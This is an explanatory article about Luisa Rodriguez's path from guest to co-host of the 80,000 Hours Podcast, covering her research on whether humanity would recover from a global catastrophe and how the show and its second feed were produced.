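# Luisa Rodriguez and the 80,000 Hours Podcast: from guest to co-host

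## The podcast before 2023 and how Rodriguez came to host it

Luisa Rodriguez is a researcher who co-hosts *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, a series of long interviews about pressing global problems and what people can do about them. The podcast is produced by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches and advises on careers with a large positive effect on the world. Rodriguez joined the organisation as a researcher in autumn 2021, and Robert Wiblin, the show's host, interviewed her that November. In March 2023 she became a host alongside Wiblin, who had conducted most of the interviews since the first episode in June 2017. By late 2026, the show's page also listed a third host, Zershaaneh Qureshi.

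Nearly all the public information about this change comes from 80,000 Hours' own episode transcripts, staff posts and reviews of its work. These sources are reliable for dates and job titles but less so for motives, because the speakers are colleagues, and often friends, talking on their employer's podcast.

### 80,000 Hours and the ideas behind it

80,000 Hours started in 2011 and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life, at 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. Its *two-year review* (80,000 Hours, 2023) described four programmes: a website, a job board, one-on-one career advice and the podcast. The core team grew from 14 to 25 full-time-equivalent staff between December 2020 and December 2022.

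Early in 2025, the organisation turned its main effort to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In its *review: 2023 to mid-2025*, 80,000 Hours (2025) calls the transition to a world with AGI the most pressing problem. Its focus was broader when Rodriguez arrived. The staff's favourite episodes of 2021 covered industrial subsidies in South Korea and India, COVID-19 statistics, the odd beliefs of earlier centuries and neural networks.

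Effective altruism is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and the community around that project. The charity evaluator GiveWell tries to work out which charities achieve the most with each donation, and 80,000 Hours asks a similar question about jobs. Wiblin and the show's producer, Keiran Harris, wrote a short introduction to effective altruism in 2021. Their colleague Benjamin Hilton highlighted its passage on humility, which is about aspiring to know how uncertain you are and to change your mind when new evidence arrives.

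Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Derek Parfit offered one argument for it. If a disaster killed 99% of people and the survivors rebuilt, the loss would be immense, but later generations would still live. Extinction would prevent those generations from existing, so Parfit thought that going from 99% of people dying to everyone dying was much worse than going from nobody dying to 99%. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to ask whether the survivors of a catastrophe would recover, which Rodriguez later studied.

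People around 80,000 Hours gave longtermism different weights. The researcher Carl Shulman argued on the podcast in 2021 that the case for preventing existential catastrophes may not depend much on longtermism, since common sense already supports the work. Michelle Hutchinson, then assistant director of the one-on-one programme, wrote the same year about finding longtermism hard when people are suffering now.

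### The show under Wiblin

Wiblin came to 80,000 Hours in 2015 as head of research, and the podcast grew out of that job. He told the story to two student podcasters at Georgetown University, in a conversation that 80,000 Hours released in February 2022. The organisation had settled on five or ten global problems that it thought especially important, and it wanted to tell readers how to work on them. People already in those fields had the useful knowledge, so Wiblin kept interviewing them. Turning each conversation into an article was slow, and eventually he asked himself, "Can't I just not write these articles?" and began releasing the recordings instead.

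Wiblin called this laziness, partly as a joke at his own expense. But the show did start as a by-product of research into careers, and its first host was a researcher who had to learn broadcasting as he went. Rodriguez would also come to hosting from research.

According to the *80,000 Hours Podcast* page on the EA Forum, the effective altruism community's main discussion site, Wiblin was the primary host and Harris the producer. Wiblin worked alone for about the first 14 episodes before Harris joined him. Colleagues such as Arden Koehler and Howie Lempel sometimes sat in on interviews, but the show had no second regular host. Harris took the host's place once, for episode #100 in 2021, to interview Lempel, then the organisation's chief of staff, about building a career despite depression, anxiety and imposter syndrome. When Rodriguez asked her colleagues to name their favourite releases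 of that year, most of them thought of that episode first.

The podcast's audience was growing faster than its output. 80,000 Hours counted 24 interviews on the main feed in 2020, 29 in 2021 and 33 in 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, its estimate of total listening time rose from about 129,000 hours to about 275,000, and subscribers to the main feed rose from roughly 32,000 to 61,000. The listening total covers all of the organisation's feeds, including a second one it opened in 2022, so it somewhat overstates the original show's growth. Wiblin had already moved to the podcast full time at the start of 2021, so any large increase in interviews would need another person to prepare and conduct them.

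### From global development to 80,000 Hours

Rodriguez studied sociology and anthropology at Carleton College and took a master's degree in sustainable international development at Brandeis University. Her first jobs were in global development. She describes this work on her EA Forum profile as evaluating the cost-effectiveness of nonprofit and government programmes. She did it at GiveWell, a charity evaluator where she was a summer intern; Innovations for Poverty Action, which runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes; and ImpactMatters, another charity evaluator.

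She gave the fullest account of what followed at the start of her 2021 interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). She had read *The Life You Can Save*, Peter Singer's book on the duty to help people in extreme poverty, and a few other books on effective altruism. At that stage she wanted to help people alive today, mainly in poor countries. Then she slowly came to accept the arguments for longtermism. She found this "hard and scary" because it might mean changing her whole career.

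Rodriguez applied to 80,000 Hours for career advice. She does not think she had a formal advising call, but she did speak to Brenton Mayer of the one-on-one team. He had some ideas about gaining experience, but mostly thought that Wiblin might be hiring researchers, and offered to introduce her. Wiblin gave her some test tasks and then a trial, about three years before the interview, so around 2018. The trial did not lead to a job. Rodriguez was new to longtermist research and remembered the trial as very stressful. Wiblin advised her to get research experience elsewhere and perhaps come back.

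Rodriguez already had an offer from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, and Wiblin suggested that she take it if she could do longtermist research there. She took the job and researched nuclear war. In a series of posts on the EA Forum, she tried to estimate how many people a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would kill directly, how bad the resulting nuclear winter would be, and which nuclear wars were most worrying. Readers praised the series and also pointed out some mistakes in the analysis.

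Her nuclear work left her doubting that a nuclear winter would kill everyone, but she realised she did not know whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction or be as bad as extinction. She studied this as a visiting researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre for the study of large-scale risks, and then at the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. At Forethought she was research assistant to the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who was writing *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book on longtermism. After about six months he asked her to be his chief of staff, and she accepted with some reluctance.

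Meanwhile, her published work led 80,000 Hours to reconsider her. Wiblin and Koehler read her posts, and Wiblin recalled in the interview thinking that "maybe we should have hired Luisa." She replied that he had perhaps been right not to at the time. 80,000 Hours offered her a job in late 2020, about a year before the interview, but she put it off to spend a full year working with MacAskill. She reasoned that the work at 80,000 Hours could probably wait, whereas MacAskill would have had to find and train a replacement during a very busy period. She also thought, though she wasn't sure, that she had come across a wider range of longtermist views than she would have at 80,000 Hours. Wiblin said he had been sad about the delay but, having read part of the book, thought the year had been well spent.

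Rodriguez's account establishes the order of events and the part that her public writing played in the second offer. It is weaker evidence that failing a trial, taking the advice and returning with better credentials is a plan that works. She tells the story with some pride, but she was about a month into a new job and talking to the colleague who had once passed her over. Nobody tells the stories of applicants who took similar advice and never heard back.

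### A year on the website team

Rodriguez started as a researcher at 80,000 Hours nearly a year and a half before her first episode as host. Her first task was to rework the web page on the organisation's key ideas with Benjamin Todd, then the chief executive, to make it easier to take in. Koehler, who ran the website, managed her. 80,000 Hours leaves this period out of the short biography on the podcast's page, which goes straight from her work in MacAskill's office to her role as second host.

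80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists four blog posts by Rodriguez from 2022. Two were recruitment notices, one for a writer and one for a consultant on popular writing. Another was the January round-up of staff members' favourite releases of 2021, in which Harris chose the interview with Rodriguez. He wrote that she had been nervous beforehand but was "such a natural" that he at once thought of her as a replacement if Wiblin ever ran away to join the circus. He admitted he was "incredibly biased", since she was one of his favourite people. Though he was joking, the producer was already thinking of Rodriguez as a host 14 months before she became one.

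In the fourth and most substantial post, *My experience with imposter syndrome* (April 2022), Rodriguez wrote about the persistent belief that one is less able than one's record shows. She mainly argued that people who underrate themselves do not apply for ambitious jobs and avoid the feedback that would correct their opinion. If some careers do far more good than others, other people lose out too when someone mistakenly rules out the demanding ones.

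She used her own career as evidence. At Rethink Priorities, she had hedged her reports so heavily that readers couldn't tell what she thought. She kept her drafts from MacAskill for months, so she didn't get his comments when they would have helped most. She turned down a chance to make grants to reduce the likelihood of nuclear winter. In seven months at 80,000 Hours, she had avoided writing articles because she feared colleagues would think she was a bad writer, choosing projects on web analytics and the site's usability instead.

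She described a series of small tests as the remedy: cutting the needless caveats from the next report, showing a manager an early draft, saying exactly how many hours a task took, and asking for criticism. Some of the answers hurt, including substantial negative feedback from her manager on her research. She concluded that she was "a good but not phenomenal researcher" and rather better at project management and data analysis. She did not list interviewing among her strengths, though she mentioned that several people had told her they liked her podcast episode, which she had been sure went terribly.

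The general claims in the article rest on thinner evidence than the personal ones. Rodriguez cited a review of 62 studies in which estimates of how common imposter syndrome is ranged from 9% to 82%, too wide a range to be very informative. A second review, of 19 studies mostly about healthcare workers, found that it was correlated with worse job performance and less career planning, but this doesn't show which causes which. Rodriguez made clear that she was guessing when she suggested it is especially common among people trying to do a great deal of good. On 8 December 2022, before she had hosted an episode, the podcast team released her 44-minute reading of *My experience with imposter syndrome* on the main feed.

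Rodriguez had also been a second interviewer on the podcast. In June 2022 she joined Wiblin for episode #131 with Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how survivors might rebuild technology after a catastrophe. In 80,000 Hours' transcript, Wiblin opens and leads the conversation, and introduces Rodriguez as a colleague and previous guest. She asks some of the questions, including whether people could store essential knowledge in several places around the world in case survivors ever lost it. Her author page also lists episode #145, from February 2023, on the abolition of slavery, but 80,000 Hours shows that Wiblin introduced the guest and conducted the interview, so a credit in the archive does not prove that she hosted an episode.

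### The announcement

Rodriguez's move to hosting became public on 14 March 2023 with episode #146, *Robert Long on why large language models like GPT (probably) aren't conscious* (Rodriguez, Wiblin and Harris, 2023). In the introduction, Wiblin told listeners that Rodriguez had recently joined the podcasting team "as a second host" and that the two of them should be able to talk to more people than before. He reminded the audience that she had appeared as a guest and described the new episode as her "first time in the hosting chair".

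The only reason Wiblin gave for choosing Rodriguez was that she was the person he and Harris were most excited to work with when they decided to enlarge the team. He did not say whether they had considered anyone else or what she had done to prepare. The timing fits 80,000 Hours' plan to add 12 people in 2023, an increase of roughly half. Wiblin said he benefited too, because for the first time in a while he had listened to an episode as an ordinary subscriber would, without having done the background research, and felt he was learning a lot.

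## The 2021 interview on whether a global catastrophe would kill everyone

In episode #116, released on 19 November 2021, Wiblin asked Rodriguez whether the survivors of a disaster that killed between 50% and 99.99% of people would die out or recover. She had worked on the question half time for about a year and had found little earlier research. Specialists in global catastrophes offered her hypotheses but no papers, and the academic work she found was almost entirely about what might cause a collapse rather than what would follow one.

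Rodriguez distinguished two ways humanity could end. In direct extinction, everyone who survives a catastrophe dies within years or decades of it. In indirect extinction, survivors persist for centuries or longer but never regain modern technology, and a later disaster, such as an asteroid impact, kills them. She thought both unlikely. She took the stories people tell about how the last survivors die, filled in the details, and found that most no longer made sense. Wiblin noted that this did not prove humanity would survive, because the remaining danger lay mainly in things nobody had thought of.

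### Why some people would probably survive

The most common extinction story starts with a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight for up to ten years. Crops fail, and the survivors starve or freeze before they find other food. Rodriguez objected that any disaster that left survivors would almost certainly have hit some places less hard than others. In models of a war between the United States and Russia, temperatures drop by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but 5–10°C in the Southern. People in New Zealand might still grow potatoes, and people on many coasts could fish. If only 80,000 people were left, she said in the transcript that Wiblin and Harris published, it would be better to picture groups of 5,000 on different continents, all of which would have to fail, than a small city that a single earthquake could destroy.

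In another story, survivors spend so long fighting over leftover food that they start farming too late. Rodriguez replied that sociologists who study hurricanes and tsunamis find little looting or violence, and that most people gain more from growing food together than from stealing it. She could think of conflicts that petered out because people were hungry, but none in which people fought on until they all starved, and again, this would have to happen everywhere to kill everyone.

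Survivors would also have what Lewis Dartnell, in his book *The Knowledge*, calls a grace period, when they could live on supplies left from before the catastrophe. Rodriguez estimated that if half of humanity died, rationed supermarket food and grain stocks would last less than a week. If 99% died, they would last years, provided people ate the perishable food first. The second figure is a little high. Fifty times fewer people would be eating, so a week's food would last about a year, though she also estimated that grain alone could last up to a couple of weeks if half of humanity died. Her written report was much more optimistic. In it, she thought stocks would keep billions of people alive for several months to a year, based on a worked calculation that she called very rough. The discrepancy greatly affects how many people would die but has little effect on the risk of extinction, because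 a small population's grain would rot before it ran out.

After that, people would need to feed themselves. Rodriguez first assumed that humanity was doomed because she had no idea how to do any of this, then realised that about a quarter of the world's people already live by subsistence farming. She also argued that the most useful knowledge tends to be the most widely held. There are far more general practitioners than brain surgeons, and survivors would need the general practitioners more. Looking for rare but vital skills, she estimated that plenty of chemists with doctorates would survive even if 99% of people died, but she was less sure at 99.99%. She tried to ask power companies which workers they could not do without, but their press offices found the question very strange and nobody would talk to her.

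### How few people would be enough

According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the episode, rebuilding the species would take one group of around 300 people. Rodriguez was more tentative, saying that 300 people worldwide "isn't crazy" if their descendants eventually met. Her main evidence was that today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of some inherited diseases, but their population still grew rapidly.

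This is good evidence that a population can grow despite a narrow ancestry. It is much weaker evidence that 300 people could survive alone, since those ancestors lived among millions of other Europeans, with farms and markets around them. A commenter on her report noted that biologists usually define a minimum viable population as one that can also withstand natural disasters and runs of bad luck, so genetic diversity is only part of the requirement.

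Scattered survivors might still find one another. Rodriguez calculated that if 800,000 people were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would bring them together sooner, but oceans and mountains, which she left out, would keep some apart.

### How long recovery would take

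Suppose a share *s* of the population survives and then grows at a yearly rate *r*. After *t* years it has reached *s*(1 + *r*)^*t* of its original size. Setting that equal to 1 and taking logarithms gives the recovery time:

*t* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(1 + *r*)

| Share of people killed | Yearly growth | Years to regain the old population |
|---|---:|---:|
| 90% | 2.2% | about 106 |
| 90% | 1% | about 231 |
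| 99.999% | 1% | about 1,160 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | about 6,900 |

Rodriguez and Wiblin gave slightly rounder numbers in the interview, and worked out the last one during a pause in the recording. The 2.2% figure is the world's peak population growth rate, reached in the 1960s. They took 1% as typical of farming societies and 0.1% as typical of hunter-gatherers.

The death toll affects recovery time less than one might expect. Killing 99.999% of people instead of 90% leaves ten thousand times fewer survivors but makes recovery take only five times as long, whereas cutting growth from 1% to 0.1% makes it take ten times as long. Occasional setbacks also add little time. At 1% growth, a later disaster that halves the population adds about 70 years. But the formula works only if growth is positive and steady on average. A pessimist would deny that, and if births only match deaths, the population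 never recovers.

The 1% rate also needs justification. Commenters on the report put the world's population at about 10 million in 8000 BC and 800 million in 1750, which implies average growth of under 0.05% a year for most of the history of farming. At that rate, recovering from a 90% loss would take roughly 5,000 years. Wiblin's reply to this kind of worry was reasonable. He said survivors would have an almost empty planet, with the best land free to anyone who could reach it, and he thought the early United States, where the population grew very fast, might be a better comparison. So 1% is plausible for people with useful tools spreading into good land, but it is much faster than farming societies usually grew.

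Survivors would have to regain technology as well as population. Early humans took tens of thousands of years to get from foraging to industry, but Rodriguez guessed that survivors would need a couple of thousand at most. They would know that machines were possible, have old ones to take apart, and find books in at least some of the world's roughly 120,000 libraries. She thought coal would not run out first, since a single surface mine in the United States holds more than people burned in the first 60 or 70 years of the Industrial Revolution.

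Rodriguez argued against indirect extinction by comparing the time recovery would take with the natural risks during that period. Humans lasted for more than 100,000 years without industry, so asteroids and supervolcanoes must very rarely wipe out species like ours. Wiblin put the chance of one doing so during a 2,000-year recovery at perhaps a few per cent. The argument's weak point is its guess about how long recovery would take. Rodriguez herself noted that Roman concrete stood in plain sight for centuries before anyone made much use of the material again, around 1800. She also worried that humanity might repeatedly recover and collapse until it ran out of luck or fuel.

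### Hiroshima, Cuba and Bosnia

Rodriguez drew much of her confidence from places that had coped with severe damage. The atomic bomb killed about a third of Hiroshima's people and wrecked 90% of its buildings, she said, yet trains and telephones were working again around the second day, and the water pumps within days. Homes that were still standing had electricity again within about a month. When Cuba lost its Soviet supplies of fuel and machinery, it bred oxen to plough the fields. Farms produced far less than before, but there was no mass starvation. In Bosnian cities under siege, people put car engines into rivers to generate power.

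Hiroshima is the most striking case but the least relevant, because, as Rodriguez acknowledged, volunteers came in from nearby cities, sometimes bringing new equipment. After a global collapse there might be no working city nearby. Cuba had a functioning government and, as she remembered it, a year or two of warning. She didn't know whether it had imported some of the oxen while it still could. The Bosnian example is closer to a global collapse, because people were cut off for years and used what they had. It supports the claim that survivors would improvise with leftover machines, but it doesn't show that anyone could make new ones.

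The research on behaviour after disasters has the same limitation, because people who share food after a hurricane can expect help to arrive. Rodriguez made this point herself in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), where she took a much darker view of the aftermath than in the interview. If a pandemic killed half the world's population and civilisation then collapsed everywhere, she expected armed groups to seize supplies and the number of survivors to fall from 4 billion to between 10 million and 100 million. The fighting would die down once there was enough food for those left.

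Her conclusion about extinction is the same in both versions, which suggests that it doesn't depend on people being kind to each other. But someone who heard only the interview could underestimate how harsh she thought survival would be.

### The report and its critics

Rodriguez wrote the report with funding from the Forethought Foundation, one of her earlier employers, and described it as a first step. She looked at three cases and estimated the chance of extinction within about a generation:

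- **50% killed**, with buildings and climate unharmed: "exceedingly unlikely".
- **90% killed**, with major damage and a nuclear winter: "very unlikely", which one commenter quoted as 1–10%.
- **99.99% killed**, in a war with nuclear and biological weapons: "fairly unlikely".

She thought extinction would become more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. At one point in the third case she wrote "fairly likely" instead, and a commenter pointed out that this contradicted her other conclusions.

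Rodriguez used a simple calculation to show how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction. If each of *n* groups has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is *p*^*n*. If 800,000 survivors are split into groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all 800 groups is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 10,000 and the same 99% risk, it rises to 45%. Rodriguez thought 90% was the most one could reasonably assume for groups of that size, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 5,000.

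The estimate of extinction risk depends mostly on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. Rodriguez warned that shared problems, such as a cold climate or widespread distrust, would make the true risk higher. If there is a one-in-ten chance of some condition that no group can survive, the risk of extinction is at least 10% however many groups there are. Multiplying the groups' chances of dying out is useful for assessing the risk from droughts and local epidemics, but it can't be used to estimate how likely such a worldwide condition is.

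One commenter noticed that she had also started some of these calculations too early. In the first case she divided 4 billion people into groups, although she expected violence to kill nearly all of them before things settled down. The commenter suggested starting with the 10 million to 100 million survivors instead. Starting with 4 billion makes the first case look safer than it should, but correcting this probably doesn't prove the pessimists right, since the risk she calculated for only 800,000 people is still fairly low.

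Other readers disagreed about whether she was too gloomy or too hopeful. In the longest comment, a reader argued that a pandemic that killed half of humanity would not bring down industry, because half as many people need half as much food and the survivors could keep the better half of the farms and power plants. Another reader answered that frightened workers might stay at home, and that modern crops might do badly without fertiliser and pesticides. David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, appears in the report as an expert who did not expect extinction. In the comments he confirmed this, but called the probability of extinction "non-negligible".

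The objections about war were harder to answer. Rodriguez had assumed that people who could barely feed themselves would struggle to use weapons of mass destruction. A commenter replied that some groups might regain such weapons before restoring law and order, and might want revenge for billions of deaths. Another pointed out that groups who wanted peace could still attack out of fear that others would strike first. By her own record, Rodriguez had spent one or two hours on conflict in each of the first two cases. The hours she listed for all the questions in the report add up to between 13 and 23, so its estimates are better read as informed guesses than as findings.

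In the comments, Rodriguez thanked a reader who noticed that she had mistakenly dated the Ashkenazi ancestors to 600 to 800 million years ago, and she corrected the error. Another reader asked whether the research had changed her priorities. Wiblin put a similar question from Twitter to her in the interview the next year. She said the research had moved her towards giving relatively less weight to disasters that cause collapse without extinction, such as nuclear war, and more to risks from AI and to the danger of humanity lasting a long time with terrible values. She still wanted more work on nuclear war, and agreed with Wiblin that billions of deaths would be reason enough.

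### Optimism and a much hotter world

Wiblin asked Rodriguez how she was most likely to be wrong. "I'm biased toward optimism," she said, explaining that when something is technically possible and obviously useful, she tends to assume that people will do it. That assumption is central to her argument. In the report, she had discussed the Franklin expedition, whose more than 100 members died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did. She then searched a popular survival handbook for the facts that such explorers had lacked and found nearly all of them. It is reassuring that this information is in print, but a beginner would still have to learn to use it before starving.

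Her other doubt was about long-lasting damage. A nuclear winter ends within about a decade, but a hotter climate could last for thousands of years. For *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill and the researcher John Halstead had sketched a "double catastrophe" in which rival powers burn huge amounts of fossil fuel during an arms race and then fight a war that destroys industry. The survivors are left on an overheated planet, with no air conditioning and no way to remove carbon from the air. In another version, without a war, technology stagnates while emissions continue, and warming gradually weakens civilisation.

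Rodriguez said that working on these scenarios had made her more worried. She still couldn't see how they would cause extinction, but she could easily imagine a permanent halt to progress, which she considered about as bad. Wiblin was sceptical because so many things had to go wrong together. Coal would have to stay competitive for decades, and people facing extreme heat would have to refuse to try cooling the planet artificially. Rodriguez largely agreed but didn't rule it out. The scenario is important because her case relies mainly on there being mild regions and a short emergency, and this scenario has neither.

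### What later episodes added

When Rodriguez joined Wiblin to interview Dartnell in June 2022, the subject moved from whether people would survive to how they might rebuild faster. Dartnell thinks a few well-chosen facts could save survivors centuries of trial and error. He also thinks a second industrial age would have to follow a different path from the first, partly because so much of the easily reached coal and oil is gone. Rodriguez had already suggested in 2021 that someone should store tools and instructions around the world, including, half seriously, on a submarine. Dartnell had helped to supervise her report, so he is not an independent check on her conclusions.

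In July 2025 the podcast team gathered excerpts from both interviews and many others in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025), a compilation of nearly four and a half hours that Rodriguez introduced. Her four segments all come from episode #116, so they repeat her earlier estimates. The new material comes from the other guests. The biologist Kevin Esvelt talks about people who want to bring down civilisation and how AI might help them. That danger is hard to reconcile with treating each group's fate as independent, because an attacker could target all of them.

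The writer Zach Weinersmith thought a Mars colony that lost contact with Earth would probably need about a million people or more. The lowest estimate he had found was 100,000, which assumed great advances in robotics. Mars is far harsher than any place Rodriguez considered, so these numbers do not apply directly to her scenarios. Weinersmith was also counting the people needed to run an independent economy, while the 300 in episode #116 is an estimate of how many could carry on the species.

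## How the show was made: Keiran Harris, 80k After Hours and the team

Harris had been producing the show for about four years when Wiblin interviewed Rodriguez. He had no podcasting experience when he started. He was copy-editing for 80,000 Hours when Benjamin Todd asked if he would like to help Wiblin. Before that he had played poker professionally, then started a graduate degree in psychology, hoping to use ideas from philosophy to relieve guilt in people with depression or eating disorders. His thesis supervisor told him that nobody there would supervise such a project. He discovered effective altruism at about the same time and dropped out. In *Bequest*, Harris (2024) described a television drama pilot he wrote during the pandemic, whose characters start a grant-making organisation.

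The fullest account of his methods is the Georgetown conversation that 80,000 Hours released in February 2022. In it, Wiblin mentioned that he had recorded an episode the day before on whether humanity would recover if 99.9% of people died. That was almost certainly the interview with Rodriguez, so he and Harris were describing how the show worked when she was a guest.

### From topic to transcript

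At the start of each quarter, which 80,000 Hours calls a "bout", Wiblin and Harris discussed which subjects they wanted to cover and whether they had been neglecting any. In 2021 they decided that they had neglected global health and development, and made several episodes about it. Wiblin estimated that only about 10% of episodes covered the subject, although he thought it received half of the donations made by people who identify with effective altruism. He defended the imbalance by saying that the show gave the opinions of 80,000 Hours' staff and had never claimed to represent the whole community. Wiblin and Harris were also suspicious of anything in the news, with the main exception of COVID-19, because they wanted episodes to be worth hearing years later.

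Harris considered the choice of guest by far the most important decision. An editor can shorten a dull section, but Harris said that with the wrong guest they can only limit the damage. He advised new podcasters with two hours of someone's time to spend 20 minutes on a test call, and to be ruthless afterwards. Wiblin preferred to interview politicians and heads of large institutions after they retired, because before then they would have to cut anything interesting they said. This was not a strict rule, since the show had released an interview with the American politician Andrew Yang two months earlier.

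Preparation could leave five to ten pages of questions unasked. Harris wanted guests to say things they hadn't said elsewhere, so the team sometimes put a recording of an existing lecture at the start of an episode and used the interview to go further. Wiblin favoured long interviews partly because reading a guest's book and arranging a recording takes about as much work for 20 minutes of conversation as for four hours. Most guests on a publicity tour have about an hour of practised material, and he often found the best parts in the third or fourth hour, after they had used it up. Some listeners wrote in to ask for half-hour episodes instead.

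Too much preparation could make an interviewer forget what an ordinary listener doesn't know, so Harris suggested that interviewers write down their first, naive questions before reading five of a guest's papers. Wiblin's early mistake was to ask the questions he most wanted answered, such as exactly how to weigh the welfare of one species against another, even though no guest could answer them.

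Harris then coached the guests. Academics and authors tended to lecture, so he asked them to pause every couple of minutes and let Wiblin react, even if only to say that something was interesting. This was harder in remote interviews, where a guest who saw Wiblin nodding silently on a screen would assume he wanted more. Wiblin also tried to stop guests from looking at notes, because he could hear their voices change as soon as they began to read. Harris also criticized Wiblin for asking two questions at once, which invited long answers, and for laughing "maniacally" at the grimmest subjects. But he thought Wiblin had improved a great deal since the early episodes, mostly by no longer imitating a radio presenter.

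The amount of editing varied widely. Harris made almost no cuts to a two-hour conversation with the writer Cal Newport, but other guests recorded for 10, 12 or even 14 hours to produce a two-hour episode. Ben Cordell, the audio engineer, first removed filler words and false starts. Harris then cut unproductive questions and sometimes whole sections. He moved the most engaging part to the beginning, even if it came three hours into the recording, which was difficult when a speaker had referred to something said earlier. Finally, Katy Moore prepared the transcript and added links, a job Sofia Davis-Fogel had done before her.

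Harris was proud that listeners had never noticed the joins in his most difficult edits, but his editing was noticeable in the Georgetown episode. Kearney Capuano, one of the two student hosts, could stay for only about the first hour, so after Harris rearranged the sections, she kept disappearing and coming back. He had to explain this in his introduction.

### What guests could change

Guests could ask to see the questions beforehand and reject any they disliked. After the recording, they could read a transcript, cut whatever they wanted and re-record sections. Harris promised never to use anything a guest wanted left out.

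Wiblin accepted that this made for a "very softball interview" but argued that listeners learned more from it. A guest who cannot take anything back has to explain an idea while working out how someone might later use the words against them. Harris added that a careless remark could be a disaster, whereas speaking freely might make the interview 15% better, so guests who have to decide on the spot will nearly always be too careful. If they can decide afterwards, they often find that what they said was harmless. The approach depended on choosing guests with something worth explaining. Wiblin thought the hard part for them was getting their whole worldview across, and that hostile questions would not help.

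The policy is much harder to defend for powerful guests. Wiblin agreed that someone should ask them difficult questions, but he thought his method might work better even with Joe Biden, who would otherwise refuse the interview or give evasive answers. He was probably right that trained politicians are good at evasion, but listeners to an ordinary interview can hear a guest evade a question and learn something from it. When a guest deletes an awkward exchange, nobody outside the production learns that the host asked the question.

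It is also hard to know in advance which guests deserve this much trust. In April 2022 the show released an interview with Sam Bankman-Fried about taking large risks to do good. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. A tougher interviewer might well have found out nothing, since Bankman-Fried was also deceiving his customers and investors. Still, the case is a serious problem for a method that relies on the hosts' judgement of people. 80,000 Hours used him as a cautionary tale in the 2023 edition of its career guide. The objection became more relevant as the hosts interviewed people from AI companies, including Jan Leike of OpenAI in 2023 and Nick Joseph of Anthropic in 2024, whose employers had a large stake in how they came across.

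When Wiblin disagreed with a guest, he settled on objecting once, letting the guest answer and leaving listeners to decide, because he had found that guests usually just repeated a claim if he argued against it. He recognised that some listeners took his silence for agreement. He had never held a structured debate on the show and put this down partly to cowardice, because he found it awkward to argue with someone in front of a large audience.

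Harris worried more that editing made new guests nervous. "People generally sound very smart on our show," he said, and he included Wiblin. Guests spoke about the subject they knew best, often at the height of their careers, and then the team removed their mistakes. New guests were comparing themselves with the edited versions of earlier ones. Guests also remember the conversation as it was before the cuts, which may be part of the reason Rodriguez was so sure hers had gone terribly.

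The same polish could make the show seem elitist to listeners, which Harris thought was perhaps the most serious criticism of it. Most interviews closed with advice on what to do about the problem discussed, and Wiblin was willing to spend half an hour on this even if only six people could use it. Someone who could never become an AI researcher might conclude that they had nothing to offer. Harris hoped that more episodes about mental health would help. The one he had recorded with Howie Lempel was the most popular the show had released, judging by listeners' feedback and the time they spent on it. In it, Lempel, who had an intimidating CV, described how badly he had struggled.

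### 80k After Hours

The episode with Lempel was also one of the experiments that persuaded the team to start a second feed, 80k After Hours. 80,000 Hours (2022) explained in its February 2022 announcement that it had been trying out audio versions of articles and informal chats between colleagues, and that people who loved Wiblin's interviews might not be interested in these. A separate feed would also let the team make things for small audiences, or for people who already knew a lot about effective altruism, without confusing everyone else.

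80k After Hours launched with three episodes. Harris chose the Georgetown conversation as the first, though he admitted it was a strange place to begin for anyone who had never heard of the show. In another, Alex Lawsen gave advice to students. The third seems to have been an introduction to the feed, which the team mentioned when replying to a reader who congratulated them on finally settling on a name. 80,000 Hours lists only the other two for that month in its archive of full episodes.

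The plans for 80k After Hours were more adventurous than most of what followed. 80,000 Hours suggested that listeners might hear a structured debate about deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, or a staged reading of a play set in 2750. The archive has 13 full episodes from roughly its first two years, on subjects including shrimp welfare, forecasting the war in Ukraine and running a university group. Rodriguez took part in two of them in spring 2023, as she was starting to host. In one, she and Harris discussed free will and what it is like never to feel lasting guilt, which was close to the idea he had once wanted to turn into a therapy.

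The feed eventually became mostly highlights, which the audio team cut from the main interviews for people short of time or daunted by the length. 80,000 Hours advertised these as 15 to 30 minutes long, although later ones often ran longer. Play Podcasts' *80k After Hours* lists 109 episodes, 48 of them from 2024. Fifteen of the last 17 are highlights.

The other two belong to a series of unscripted conversations that Matt Reardon and several colleagues recorded on video, usually late at night and outside working hours. Reardon thought the people he knew in effective altruism were much more cheerful than its online discussions suggested. He wanted to introduce listeners to people doing valuable work without being famous for it, and to offer something shorter than a three-hour interview with an expert.

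Reardon called the series *Actually After Hours* and asked for feedback after three episodes. Several listeners couldn't tell what they were supposed to get out of the first two. One stopped halfway through the first, having learned little and found it less fun than Netflix, while another enjoyed its loose style and felt among friends. They mostly preferred the third, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, because it dealt with career advice and how 80,000 Hours gave it, though one person found it hard to hear Patel focus on the few people likely to have the most impact. The comments were few and came from people who already followed effective altruism closely, but those were also the people Reardon wanted to reach.

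One listener proposed "80k Off The Clock" as a better title, and the series later became *Off the Clock*. Reardon had been aiming for episodes of less than an hour, but the seventh lasted 84 minutes and the eighth 103. He left 80,000 Hours in spring 2025. In the eighth episode, released on 1 April, he and two colleagues discussed what would happen to the show. That episode was the last of the series on the feed.

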